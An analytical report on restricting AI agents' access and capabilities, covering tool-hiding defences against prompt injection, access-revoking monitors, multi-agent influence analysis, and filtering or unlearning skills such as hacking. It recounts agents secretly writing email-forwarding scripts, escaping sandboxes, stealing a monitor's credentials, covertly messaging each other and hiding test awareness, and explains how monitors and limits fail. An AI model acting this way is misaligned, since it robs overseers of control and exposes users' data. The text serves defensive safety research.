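Suppose a manager asks an office assistant to move Thursday's budget meeting to next week. The assistant needs to read the manager's calendar for those two weeks, see when the other attendees are free and change the time of one event. It does not need to know what the attendees are doing when they are busy. The calendar software can notify them, so the assistant does not need email either. It needs the calendar access for perhaps five minutes.

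In practice, companies often choose an agent's tools when they set it up. The agent then permanently holds every tool it might ever need, as Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. For an office assistant, that could look like this:

| Access the assistant has | What this task needs | Harm the surplus allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit every calendar the manager can open | Two weeks of one calendar, free times for attendees, and one event to edit | Deleting other meetings, or revealing a confidential one |
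| Read the whole mailbox | Nothing | Following instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email |
| Send email as the manager | Nothing | Leaking documents, or making promises in the manager's name |
| Open, share and delete files | Nothing | Sharing the budget with an outsider, or deleting the only copy |
| Browse the web with the manager's accounts logged in | Nothing | Buying things or submitting forms |
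| Keep all this access until somebody removes it | About five minutes | Doing any of the above next month |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. Email is the obvious place to hide them, but an outsider could also put them in a meeting description. The narrow assistant could still follow them, but it could do little more than move the meeting to a bad time.

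Unnecessary access can also matter when there is no attacker. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in November 2026. After its context was reset, one of OpenAI's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI is unsure why it wrote them. An agent without email access could have written the same scripts, but they would not have worked.

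The narrow assistant is also less useful. If the attendees have no free hour in common next week, it cannot write to them to negotiate, so it has to go back to the manager.

### Showing an agent fewer tools

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested whether hiding risky tools protects an agent. They built a simulated office with about 100 tools for calendars, email and files, and gave the agent 182 tasks. In 80 of these, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had the authority to use it.

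The method labels each tool by risk. Reading is low risk, making an easily reversed change is medium, and sending, sharing, deleting and paying are high. A medium- or high-risk tool becomes available only when the agent needs it for the next step towards its goal and a trusted step has supplied the authorisation. For example, the agent can use the tool that changes a calendar event only after it has looked up that event.

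The researchers then gave the agent emails and files containing hidden instructions to use a risky tool. They tested each way of choosing the menu with 240 such attempts. The agent in the main test was a simple program that obeyed every hidden instruction if the tool was on its menu.

| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Hidden instructions that worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
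| All of them | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten whose descriptions best match the request | 2.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Those it could run at that moment | 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The same, with risk labels and authorisation | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

They also compared the last two methods on seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. Every model followed the hidden instructions 25% of the time without the authorisation check and never with it. The check increased token use per task by about 17%, and the models still completed every task that properly required a risky tool.

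These zeros follow almost directly from the design, because an agent cannot use a tool that is not on its menu if the surrounding software enforces the menu. The 25% also reflects the design, because the researchers built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. The experiment shows that the check works as intended, but not how often such attacks would succeed in a real office. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that they wrote the whole test themselves and have not tried the method on anyone else's.

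The cost to task success depends on a setting. The method gives each possible route to the goal a score:

number of steps + λ × total risk

where a medium-risk tool adds 1 to the total risk and a high-risk tool adds 4. It chooses the route with the lowest score. Suppose an agent could reach its goal in one high-risk step or four low-risk ones. With λ at 0.5, the risky route scores 3 and the safe route 4, so the method chooses the risky route, finds no authorisation for it and stops. With λ at 2, the scores are 9 and 4, and the agent takes the safe route. In the experiment, lowering λ from 2 to 0.5 made the agent fail half the tasks that required authorisation, and overall success fell to 89%.

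The protection also depends on who can grant authorisation. When the researchers allowed hidden text to mark an action as authorised, the attacks again worked 25% of the time. Once a tool is properly made available, the method does not control how the agent uses it, so an assistant authorised to send one email could still send the wrong text.

### Taking access back

An agent may need a file for five minutes but keep access to it all day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws access when the reason for it ends.

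In PORTICO, someone writes a contract before each task. It lists the files and commands the agent starts with, the extra ones the agent may request, the event that ends each extra permission, and what is always off limits. If the agent requests an extra file that the contract allows, PORTICO grants temporary permission to use it. The permission ends when the agreed event occurs, such as the program passing its tests. To decide whether the event has occurred, PORTICO relies on trusted sources, such as a test it ran itself, and ignores the agent's own claims that it has finished.

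To measure the effect of withdrawing access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never took it back. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reread a file after access should have ended, while the other version allowed them. In six other cases, a language model used its access properly once and then received a planted instruction to use it again, for example to change files or send data out. PORTICO blocked all six harmful actions, and the version without withdrawal allowed them.

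As with the hidden tools, an expired pass that stops working is mostly a sign that the software does its job. The costs are more informative. On 37 coding tasks, most of which required extra access at some point, Santos-Grueiro ran each setup five times:

| What the agent could use | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 92% |
| A fixed allowlist | 97% | 92% |
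| Only the starting permissions | 21% | 100% |
| Starting permissions plus temporary extras (PORTICO) | 87% | 100% |

Least privilege was nearly useless in these tests when agents had no way to request more access. Granting temporary extra permissions recovered most of the lost work, but agents using PORTICO still completed ten percentage points fewer tasks than agents with the fixed allowlist. In a smaller set of runs on real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when they kept their access throughout. Some contracts ended access too early or gave no way to get it back, and some agents never asked for it again. People will at least notice an unfinished task sooner than a permission that someone forgot to revoke.

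Another set of 17 scenarios contained tempting but forbidden files and actions. Agents broke the contract in 82% of runs with the fixed allowlist, in every run with full access, and in none with PORTICO. An allowlist of tools is too coarse to prevent this, because an agent uses the same "read a file" tool whether or not the task needs that file.

However, Santos-Grueiro used the same contracts to run PORTICO and to score it, so the zero shows that PORTICO enforced the contracts but not that the contracts were right. In the main test on real software projects, no agent broke its contract in 14 tasks, even with full access. The evidence of a safety benefit therefore comes from tasks built to tempt the agent. Nobody measured how long the contracts took to write, which may determine whether companies would use them.

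Withdrawing access also does not erase what an agent has already read. An assistant that has read a salary list still has it in its context after losing access to the file.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Checking each permission separately can miss harm that comes from using several permissions together or one permission many times. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of a support agent that is allowed to open individual customer records. It opens 200 of them, one authorised request at a time, and compiles them into a database that no employee has permission to export.

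The problem is harder with several agents. Suppose the office assistant can write notes to a shared folder, and a purchasing agent reads that folder before it approves invoices. Each permission is harmless on its own, but together they may let anyone who can influence the assistant's notes, perhaps through a meeting invitation, influence payments.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before a company deploys its agents. It starts with a map of the company as a tree, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, teams and individual resources such as files. The distance between two resources is

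*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. Each extra level of shared structure divides the distance by four. With *F* at 1.75, two resources in the same finance department at depth 2 are 0.055 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource that share only a division at depth 1 are 0.219 apart.

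Two agents are connected if one can write something that the other can read, or if they can message each other. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions, because a reply can carry instructions back. For agents connected through a shared resource, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read, and for agents that message each other, it compares everything that both can do. If the distance reaches a threshold chosen by the company, the first agent counts as able to influence the second. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself plus everything that can be done by the agents it can influence, directly or through other agents.

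A company satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may stretch over too great a distance. The company must have explicitly allowed every influence between agents, which is restriction by default applied to connections. And no group of agents may show one of these patterns:

- One agent influences another and also controls the approval that the other needs.
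- One agent influences the agent that approves its requests.
- A chain of influence joins parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

In Parisel's invented company, one agent writes evidence that a second agent reads before approving the release of a resource to the first. Both agents are well within their individual limits, so a reviewer who checked each one separately would pass both, but the method flags them as a pair.

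Parisel proves that the distance between two resources is never more than the larger of their distances to any third resource. So if agents are connected only through shared resources, their combined reach is no wider than that of the widest single agent in the chain, and keeping each agent narrow keeps the whole chain narrow. Agents that message each other can exceed this limit, because they may have no resource in common. Parisel also proves that lowering the influence threshold or adding agents to a group never removes a warning about these patterns.

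Neither proof shows that a flagged group would do harm or that an unflagged one is safe. The method depends on an accurate map of the company's resources, sensitivities and approvals, and on sensible thresholds. It does not account for time or the order of events, so it would miss the 200 customer records. It also assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it. The analysis excludes influence below the threshold, so an agent could sway its own approver without triggering a warning if all their permissions lay within one team.

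The method errs in the opposite direction with messages, by overstating what each agent can reach. If a coordinating agent can message every other agent, and their permissions differ enough, the method treats each agent as having the reach of all of them. It might then flag most of the company, and reviewers could stop taking the warnings seriously. Parisel has not tried it on a real organisation, so nobody knows how many of its warnings would be useful.

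### Where the limits fail

People often grant more access than a task needs because it saves time. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread extremely quickly in early 2026, runs directly on the user's computer with the user's own permissions unless it is isolated, so an attacker who takes over the agent also controls the computer. Huawei Cloud warns OpenClaw users "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". A manager whose AI assistant asks for approval five times to move one meeting will be tempted to do that. Stix and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to widen their access.

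Limits also fail when somebody sets them up wrongly, as Anthropic and its testing partner did when they left an internet connection open. Such mistakes are easier to make when developers, deployers and cloud providers divide the work, since each may assume that another has closed the gap. Better monitors do not solve this problem, because they follow the rules that people give them. For example, if a PORTICO contract grants access to the wrong file, PORTICO will allow that access. Once a developer has published an agent openly, only the people who run it can enforce limits on it.

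A more capable system also needs fewer mistakes to get out. Suppose 20 small openings remain in a company's defences, and a system has a 5% chance of finding and exploiting each one. The chance that it gets through at least one is 64%. If the company closes 15 of them, the chance falls to 23%. If a later model has a 20% chance with each opening, the remaining five give it a 67% chance, which is worse than before the company started. (This treats the openings as independent, which is a simplification.)

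Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that an AI system's authority now matters more than its intelligence. Anthropic's misconfigured connection supports this, but OpenAI's case fits less well, because the agents had no authority to access the internet and used their skill to get online. Limits on access and limits on skill therefore depend on each other. The less a model knows about breaking into computers, the longer the limits on its access are likely to last.

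### Containment without detection

After the incidents of summer 2026, AI companies tightened the limits on their agents. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI's capabilities have grown faster than the ability to detect loss of control, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

Controlling an AI system requires being able to stop it as well as limiting its access. People can only decide to stop it if they know something has gone wrong, and a limit that has failed silently looks the same from outside as one that is working.

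A limit with a 1% chance of failing each week has a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year. The damage depends largely on how long the failure goes unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents within an hour of noticing unusual traffic. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that the agents had by then obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool. A monitor that an agent can reach may therefore fail together with the limits it is supposed to check.

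People also need to know whether an order to stop has worked. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another agent, which the system had given part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article recommends that operators show they can withdraw authority from every delegated process and confirm the result with independent records. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells a team of agents to stop and checks that none of them can still reach its systems. Agents would get no access until they passed the drill.

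Detection works best when harm builds up slowly enough for people to interrupt it. It cannot replace limits, which matter most for actions that nobody can undo. For example, if an AI assistant emails the salary list to a stranger, an alarm a minute later does not get it back.

Narrow limits also make detection easier. If an assistant has full access to the mailbox, an email that leaks a document may look like any other message in the records. If it can access only one calendar event, a request for the mailbox is itself a warning. Bengio and colleagues recommend checks before each tool call partly because they reveal attempts to gain more access. Somebody still has to act on the warnings, which OpenAI's staff failed to do after the alert in June.

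## Whether the capabilities that threaten control can be separated from useful ones

Limits on an agent's access last longer if the agent is bad at getting round them, so it would help if developers could remove the skills needed to escape and still have a useful product. Most of the filtering and unlearning experiments removed a subject, such as dual-use biology, medicine or viral proteins. A subject has its own vocabulary and documents, so a classifier can find most of the relevant material. Loss of control depends more on general skills such as planning, coding and persuasion, and a list of key terms can't identify planning.

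### Why a skill is harder to remove than a subject

Barez and colleagues treat knowledge as fairly localised, like a single fact or pattern, and a capability as something that arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. They argue that both are harder to remove when they are less closely tied to particular training examples. A developer can find the examples behind a memorised address and, with more work, the documents behind a whole subject, but nobody can do this for problem-solving, which develops from language understanding and reasoning together.

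Unlearning may not have a clear meaning for abilities such as planning. It usually aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen a certain part of its training data, so developers must be able to identify that part. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives edge detection as an ability for which this may be impossible. An image model can learn to detect the boundaries between objects from nearly any photograph. Planning seems similar, since recipes, travel guides, bug reports and crime novels all contain plans. Removing every text that contains a plan would leave little training data.

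A model can also retain what *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) calls a derived capability, a skill that remains after the model stops reproducing the examples that taught it. For example, a model may still apply a way of reasoning to other problems after it has stopped reproducing the worked solutions it learned from. Checking whether it still gives the old answers therefore cannot show whether the skill is gone.

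Filtering has worked for biology, which is weak evidence that it would work for planning but better evidence that it would work for the facts a plan depends on. For example, an agent that copies itself to another company's servers needs to know how that company checks its customers' identity, and a developer could probably filter that out. Anthropic has run its own filtering experiment and calls it an open question, even within science, how far filters can target harmful information, since general scientific ability helps both harmful and legitimate work.

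Removing knowledge of a subject from a model can also damage its general skills. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied the unlearning method RMU to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The final answers no longer contained the targeted information, but the written reasoning still did. The models also did significantly worse on hard maths and science tests, although the unlearning was not meant to affect those skills.

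### Planning and coding

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that threaten control, starting with agentic capabilities such as planning and using tools. An agent needs these to book a trip, handle a refund or fix a program. One mitigation they discuss is research on separating agency from the ability to predict, but that research aims to build a system that does not act by itself, so it would not produce a safer agent.

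The closest thing to a removal experiment is *Reveal and Release* (2025), which tried to make a model forget how to code. It used the model's own solutions to programming exercises as the material to forget, and school maths problems as the material to retain, because earlier work had found that coding and maths activate overlapping parts of a network. The share of exercises that the model solved at the first attempt fell to zero, while the model reportedly kept its maths ability. A rival method, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, slightly improved its coding instead.

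A score of zero is striking, but the exercises were short, and a model that still understands code can fail them if it no longer writes programs that run. The researchers had also trained it to keep the kind of maths they tested, so the result doesn't show what happened to its other abilities, such as following complicated instructions. Losing all coding ability would be fine for a chatbot that tracks parcels but would severely limit most agents, because they act largely by writing commands and scripts.

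### Hacking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds cyberattacks, AI research, and earning or seizing money and computing power to the capabilities that undermine control. Of these, hacking is the one that Anthropic, a leading developer, has publicly tried to limit in its own models. ITPro reports that Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks.

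According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model still improved substantially at hacking because it became more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but stayed far behind at turning them into working attacks. Mythos 5.1, released later, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's hacking tests.

Finding security flaws is plausibly separable from exploiting them, because finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, whereas building an attack takes specialised techniques that few programmers need. If so, this would help with control, because an agent cannot break out of its containment with a flaw it cannot exploit.

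The comparison is not controlled, though, because Opus 5 and the Mythos models may differ in many ways besides hacking practice. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had no training on security tasks either, and it was very good at building attacks. If Mythos 5 also had no such training, something else explains the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports that the model is better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Withholding the training may keep a model behind its strongest contemporaries, but so far it has not stopped each new model from being better at hacking than the last.

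### Situational awareness

People want AI systems to have some situational awareness. A coding assistant should know which tools it has, when its knowledge ends, and whether it is working on a live database or a practice copy. In the incidents of summer 2026, Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated ones. A model with less awareness of its surroundings might make that mistake more often.

Barez and colleagues have proposed using unlearning to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues say research on whether developers can prevent this awareness is still in its early stages. Anyone who tried would have trouble proving success, because researchers usually measure the awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". AI companies have reported fewer of these remarks in some newer models. But Donnelly, Chapple and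 colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that a model that has stopped noticing tests looks the same by this measure as one that has stopped mentioning them.

To study test awareness that a model does not state, researchers trained a model with 27 billion weights to put a marker in its final answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Telling the model that the session was a test or real use strongly changed how often the marker appeared, so the marker largely tracks what the model recognises. Researchers can now use it to check whether a detector finds unstated awareness. They can also use it to measure whether test awareness has been removed, but nobody has yet used it to show that removal works.

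Part of situational awareness is plain knowledge, such as the names of common tests and how laboratories run them. A filter could catch much of this knowledge because it is much like a topic. The rest is inferring a test from clues, such as a scenario that is too tidy or a company website with only one page. A model that reads well enough to help a lawyer with a contract will presumably notice such clues.

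### Deception and evading oversight

Novelists, poker players and people who train staff to spot scams have honest uses for a model that understands deception. The evidence here concerns how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a blocklist to remove writing about AI from a model's pretraining data, and the model behaved in misaligned ways less often than an unfiltered one. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, amounting to about 1% of the data, worked much better, cutting the misalignment rate on one set of questions from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems raised it to 51%.

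A model trained this way can presumably still write a liar's dialogue when asked, so the results are not evidence that it is unable to deceive.

Evading oversight draws on similar skills, plus some knowledge of monitoring software, which engineers also need to maintain that software. Developers have tried to train models not to evade oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that, in early results, this training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, and that penalties can teach models to produce outputs that get past the monitor.

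### Reading people, persuading them, and self-copying

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe, lets a tutor see why a pupil keeps getting fractions wrong. Persuasion helps a doctor convince a patient to finish a course of antibiotics. These two are probably the hardest capabilities on the list to separate from useful ones, because manipulating someone and explaining something to them both depend on knowing what the listener thinks, and differ mostly in the speaker's aim and honesty. The mitigations that Bengio and colleagues discuss do not include removing either capability, and the main filtering and unlearning experiments did not test this, though smaller studies may have.

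None of these sources describes an attempt to remove self-copying. It consists of ordinary steps that cloud engineers do every day, such as renting a server, moving files and starting a program. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which two older models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps. A model must complete every step to copy itself, so blocking one is enough. In early 2026, the step that held models back was passing a cloud company's identity checks. That obstacle is outside the model, and stricter checks would strengthen it without any change to the model.

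Restricting capabilities by default works better than a blocklist only when less of the danger comes from capabilities that can't be separated from useful ones than from capabilities nobody foresaw. Planning, persuasion and theory of mind all add to the danger that can't be separated, which could easily be most of the danger from a general-purpose agent.

### Rebuilding a skill from what remains

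A capability that developers manage to withhold may still come back. Barez and colleagues worry that a model that has unlearned one way of making a dangerous chemical could find another that uses different materials and might be harder to detect. This is a conjecture, and the best measurements of the effect come from a less dangerous subject than chemistry.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models to predict chess moves using only games without checks. When given positions with a check, these models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on games with checks. The models had learned which replies were good from games that contained no checks.

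In one chess experiment, a model read games containing checks but was not trained on the replies. It put about 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. When the researchers resumed training on the replies, the model moved about a third of its probability onto legal moves, using less than 1% of the training that a new model would need. Its ranking of the legal moves did not change, because it was already nearly right. Withholding the replies had therefore removed the rule that a check must be answered, but left most of the model's judgement about which legal moves were good. If hacking or persuasion works the same way, filtering the training data would mostly remove the part that is quickest to relearn.

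Filters also leak, and a small leak matters more than one might expect. For replies to check and for naming the capitals of countries, Marosi and Antal could predict the result with a simple formula. Compare models that are equally good at everything else. If a model trained on a share *f* of the examples of a skill, then

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

where odds(1) are the odds that a model trained on all the examples answers correctly, and odds(0) are the odds for a model trained on none. In an invented case, an ordinary model is right 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1, and a model with no examples is right half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1.

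| Share of examples that gets through the filter | Odds of a right answer | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 10.8 | 92% |
| 1% | 1.98 | 66% |
| None | 1 | 50% |

A filter that caught nine in ten examples would have little effect here. The formula's predictions were less accurate for other skills, such as closing brackets, unless the researchers fitted it to each skill.

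### Looking it up and working it out

An agent does not need to have learned a skill in training if it can read about it. The filtered biology models answered questions well once the relevant abstract was in the prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to "work for a time" but fail as models improve, unless developers also stop models from reasoning about dangerous material they are given.

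The material can also already be in the system. When a company revokes an agent's skill, such as moving money between accounts, it may leave behind helper programs, notes in the agent's memory and records of past transfers. *OBLIVION* (2026) studies whether an agent can reconstruct the revoked skill from these. Removing the skill from the model's weights would not delete this material.

An agent can sometimes make a tool it was not given. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a drawing of a machine part and asked for a 3D model of it, but deliberately gave it no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 wrote its own image-processing program, extracted the shape from the raw pixels and built the 3D model. It did this repeatedly, while no competing model managed it in five attempts. The task was a test of persistence, and Anthropic presents the result as a strength, but the same persistence would help an agent replace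 a tool withheld for safety.

Models can also produce knowledge that no document contains, so filtering their training data no longer puts a firm limit on their knowledge. The flaw that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet in July 2026 was previously unknown, so no filter could have removed a description of it. In the same year, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

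An agent can learn hacking and mathematics by trying thousands of ideas and keeping the ones that succeed, because it can find out in seconds whether an attack works and a computer can check a proof. It cannot learn in the same way whether a pathogen spreads, because somebody has to grow it in a laboratory. Filtering should therefore keep agents from acquiring dangerous biology skills for longer than hacking skills. This is a problem for control because hacking is the skill that agents have used to escape their limits.

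### What happens as models improve

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, which seems to conflict with O'Brien's prediction. Marosi and Antal explain how both can be right. As their chess models improved, those with no training on replies to check fell further behind ordinary models at that skill, from roughly 13% of an ordinary model's odds to about 1.4%. But the better a model was in general, the less training it needed to catch up.

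One experiment used models of 7 billion weights that had never trained on text stating a country's capital, then restored that text at several points in training. In one run, catching up from the last three points took 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the training that a new model would need. In a second run, it took 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Teaching the model a scrambled list of capitals from the final point took 12 times as long as teaching it the true one, so the model had already learned something that helped it learn the true list.

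Skill in a programming language returned in a similar way. When Marosi and Antal filtered 97% of the text about Rust out of a model's training data, 18% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, meaning a computer accepted them as valid code. An unfiltered model reached 45%. After they returned the missing text and trained for a further 13% of the original run, the filtered model reached 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered one.

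Low test scores barely predicted this. Among 207 runs in which the models scored near the bottom on the withheld skill, the scores predicted which of two models would relearn it with less training only 53% of the time. Comparing each model with an equally advanced one trained on the missing data gave the right answer 85% of the time. A developer who argues that a system is safe because it fails a test should therefore also estimate how close the system is to passing. The chess and web-text models were much smaller than leading systems. An agent would also need the right examples and a way to train on them, so these results apply better to a developer's own later training than to an escape.

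### Whether partial removal buys enough time

The best reply to these objections is that removal does not have to be perfect to help. A system that is worse at hacking takes longer and fails more often, which gives people more chances to notice. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance each week of exposing an agent's preparations for an escape. They would have a 20% chance of catching an agent that needs one week to prepare and an 83% chance of catching one that needs eight.

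This reply is sound, but it depends on the monitoring. If the weekly chance were 2%, the figures would be 2% and 15%. Failure also has to have consequences for the agent, because otherwise it can keep trying until it succeeds. Failed attempts therefore have to set off alarms, and people have to respond, which they did not do at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

Delay also helps outside the laboratory, for example by giving companies time to repair their software before models that can attack it become common. The work on chess is encouraging here, because Marosi and Antal could use small models to predict how much a filter would delay a skill in larger ones. A developer could in principle estimate before an expensive training run whether a filter would delay a skill long enough to be useful. In chess, too, filtering lasted longer than unlearning, since models that had never learned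 a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to acquire it as models that had learned and then unlearned it. Bengio and colleagues call the curation and filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a published model.

### Withholding knowledge of the safeguards

Knowledge of a particular monitor can be separated from useful work, though planning may be inseparable from it. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that developers could gain a lot of safety, with almost no loss of general ability, by removing documents that describe how models work internally and how developers detect and neutralise misaligned ones. A crude version would drop the main AI safety forums and the preprint site where most machine-learning papers appear, while a careful version would pick out individual documents.

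Discussion of control and testing methods is the most promising target for removal on the list, because it has its own vocabulary and websites, and few customers need it. However, nobody has tested the estimate that removing it would sacrifice little useful capability. O'Brien has begun to study how much of this discussion common training sets contain, aiming to filter it out and see how models change.

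The companies building the most capable models have the least reason to give up the capabilities that filtering removes. They want AI systems to do AI research and increasingly use them to oversee other AI systems. An overseer trained without any material about evasion may fail to detect it. A developer could train two models, one on filtered data to do the work and one on unfiltered data to oversee it. That would add the cost of a second training run, and the unfiltered model would need guarding.

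An agent with web access can look up how its monitors work even if that knowledge was withheld from its training data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had read about their test online. But such a search leaves a record, and few ordinary tasks would involve one.

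## Limiting whole systems, and what it costs

A developer who cannot remove planning or coding from a general-purpose agent can still build a different kind of system. Most jobs that people give to AI do not require a system that can attempt anything and act by itself. Several researchers have therefore proposed limiting the kind of system that companies build, so that developers would not have to find and remove individual skills.

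### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre set out one such limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He treats AGI as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). He argues that people can manage systems with one or two of these properties, and that the danger lies in systems with all three.

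Bengio and colleagues use this scheme in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Their examples are AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), a robotic lawn mower, and a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The table adds three systems for comparison.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High, at one task |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
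| Superhuman self-driving car | High | Low | High, at one task |
| Chatbot without tools | Low | High | High |
| Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop | High | High | Low |
| The agents that broke into Hugging Face | High | High | High |

AlphaFold does nothing until somebody gives it a protein sequence, and people decide what to do with the structure it predicts. A self-driving car acts on its own, but it would need skills far beyond driving to stop its owner from switching it off. Bengio and colleagues call the car's loss-of-control risk negligible. It could still kill people on the road, but that is an ordinary safety problem.

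The scheme has at least one awkward case, because it would rate a narrow system that is very good at hacking as manageable. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It had no general abilities and hardly any intelligence, yet it spread to an estimated 6,000 machines and its author could not call it back. Administrators cleaned it up within days, so this was not a lasting loss of control, but a narrow system that is very good at hacking would be harder to clean up.

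Bengio and colleagues identify a line of research for limiting each property. Developers can limit autonomy through sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can directly affect. They can limit generality by using unlearning to suppress skills in high-risk subjects. They can limit intelligence by using systems only as capable as the job requires, since many people use the best models to look up facts, summarise text or brainstorm.

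Using a large model only for hard requests can save money. Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests, 800 of them simple, and pays 1 cent per request for a small model and 10 cents for a large one. Sending every request to the large model costs $100, while sending the simple ones to the small model brings the total down to $28. But a user can still get harmful results from weaker models by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to different models.

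All three properties come in degrees and can change after release. A chatbot becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a browser, so a limit on the kind of system also has to cover what customers build with it.

### Services and scientists instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. He expected it to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. One might translate, another design circuits, and another test the designs. A service that develops new services would make the collection general, since it could produce a translator or a circuit designer on request. He argued that even AI research could be automated without a system that improves itself, because research consists of many separate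 tasks, with people choosing the aims.

Generality came instead from companies training single models on nearly everything and then specialising them, so a company that buys a translation service today often gets a general model with a system prompt. The way companies now divide work among agents resembles Drexler's bounded tasks. The agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 also had bounded tasks and were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Services therefore stay separate only if somebody controls the connections between them.

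Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without acting or pursuing goals. It has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by averaging over the theories, each weighted by how probable it is. For a question about whether an action would do harm, that gives

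P(harm) = P(harm | theory 1) × P(theory 1) + P(harm | theory 2) × P(theory 2) + …

This makes the system useful as a guard for ordinary agents. In an invented case, an agent wants to delete some old files, and there are three theories about what the files do:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
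| One team uses them occasionally | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| A payment system depends on them | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The total is about 4.4%, so a guard that blocks anything above 1% would stop the deletion. Using only the most probable theory, the guard would have allowed it. The result depends on which theories are listed, and a guard whose list left out the payment system would have approved the deletion.

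A system that only answers questions could still give answers that steer people, as Bostrom feared. A user could also easily turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which command would best advance some goal, runs the command and reports the result.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The charity analyst Holden Karnofsky illustrated the idea of "tool AI" with Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to you. In reply, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will keep turning such tools into agents, because agents are more useful.

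Part of Gwern's argument is economic. Say a job takes 20 steps of ten seconds each, and a person needs five minutes to approve each step. With approvals the job takes about 103 minutes, and without them it takes a little over three. A company that drops the approvals can do the work about 30 times faster, so its competitors will be under pressure to drop theirs.

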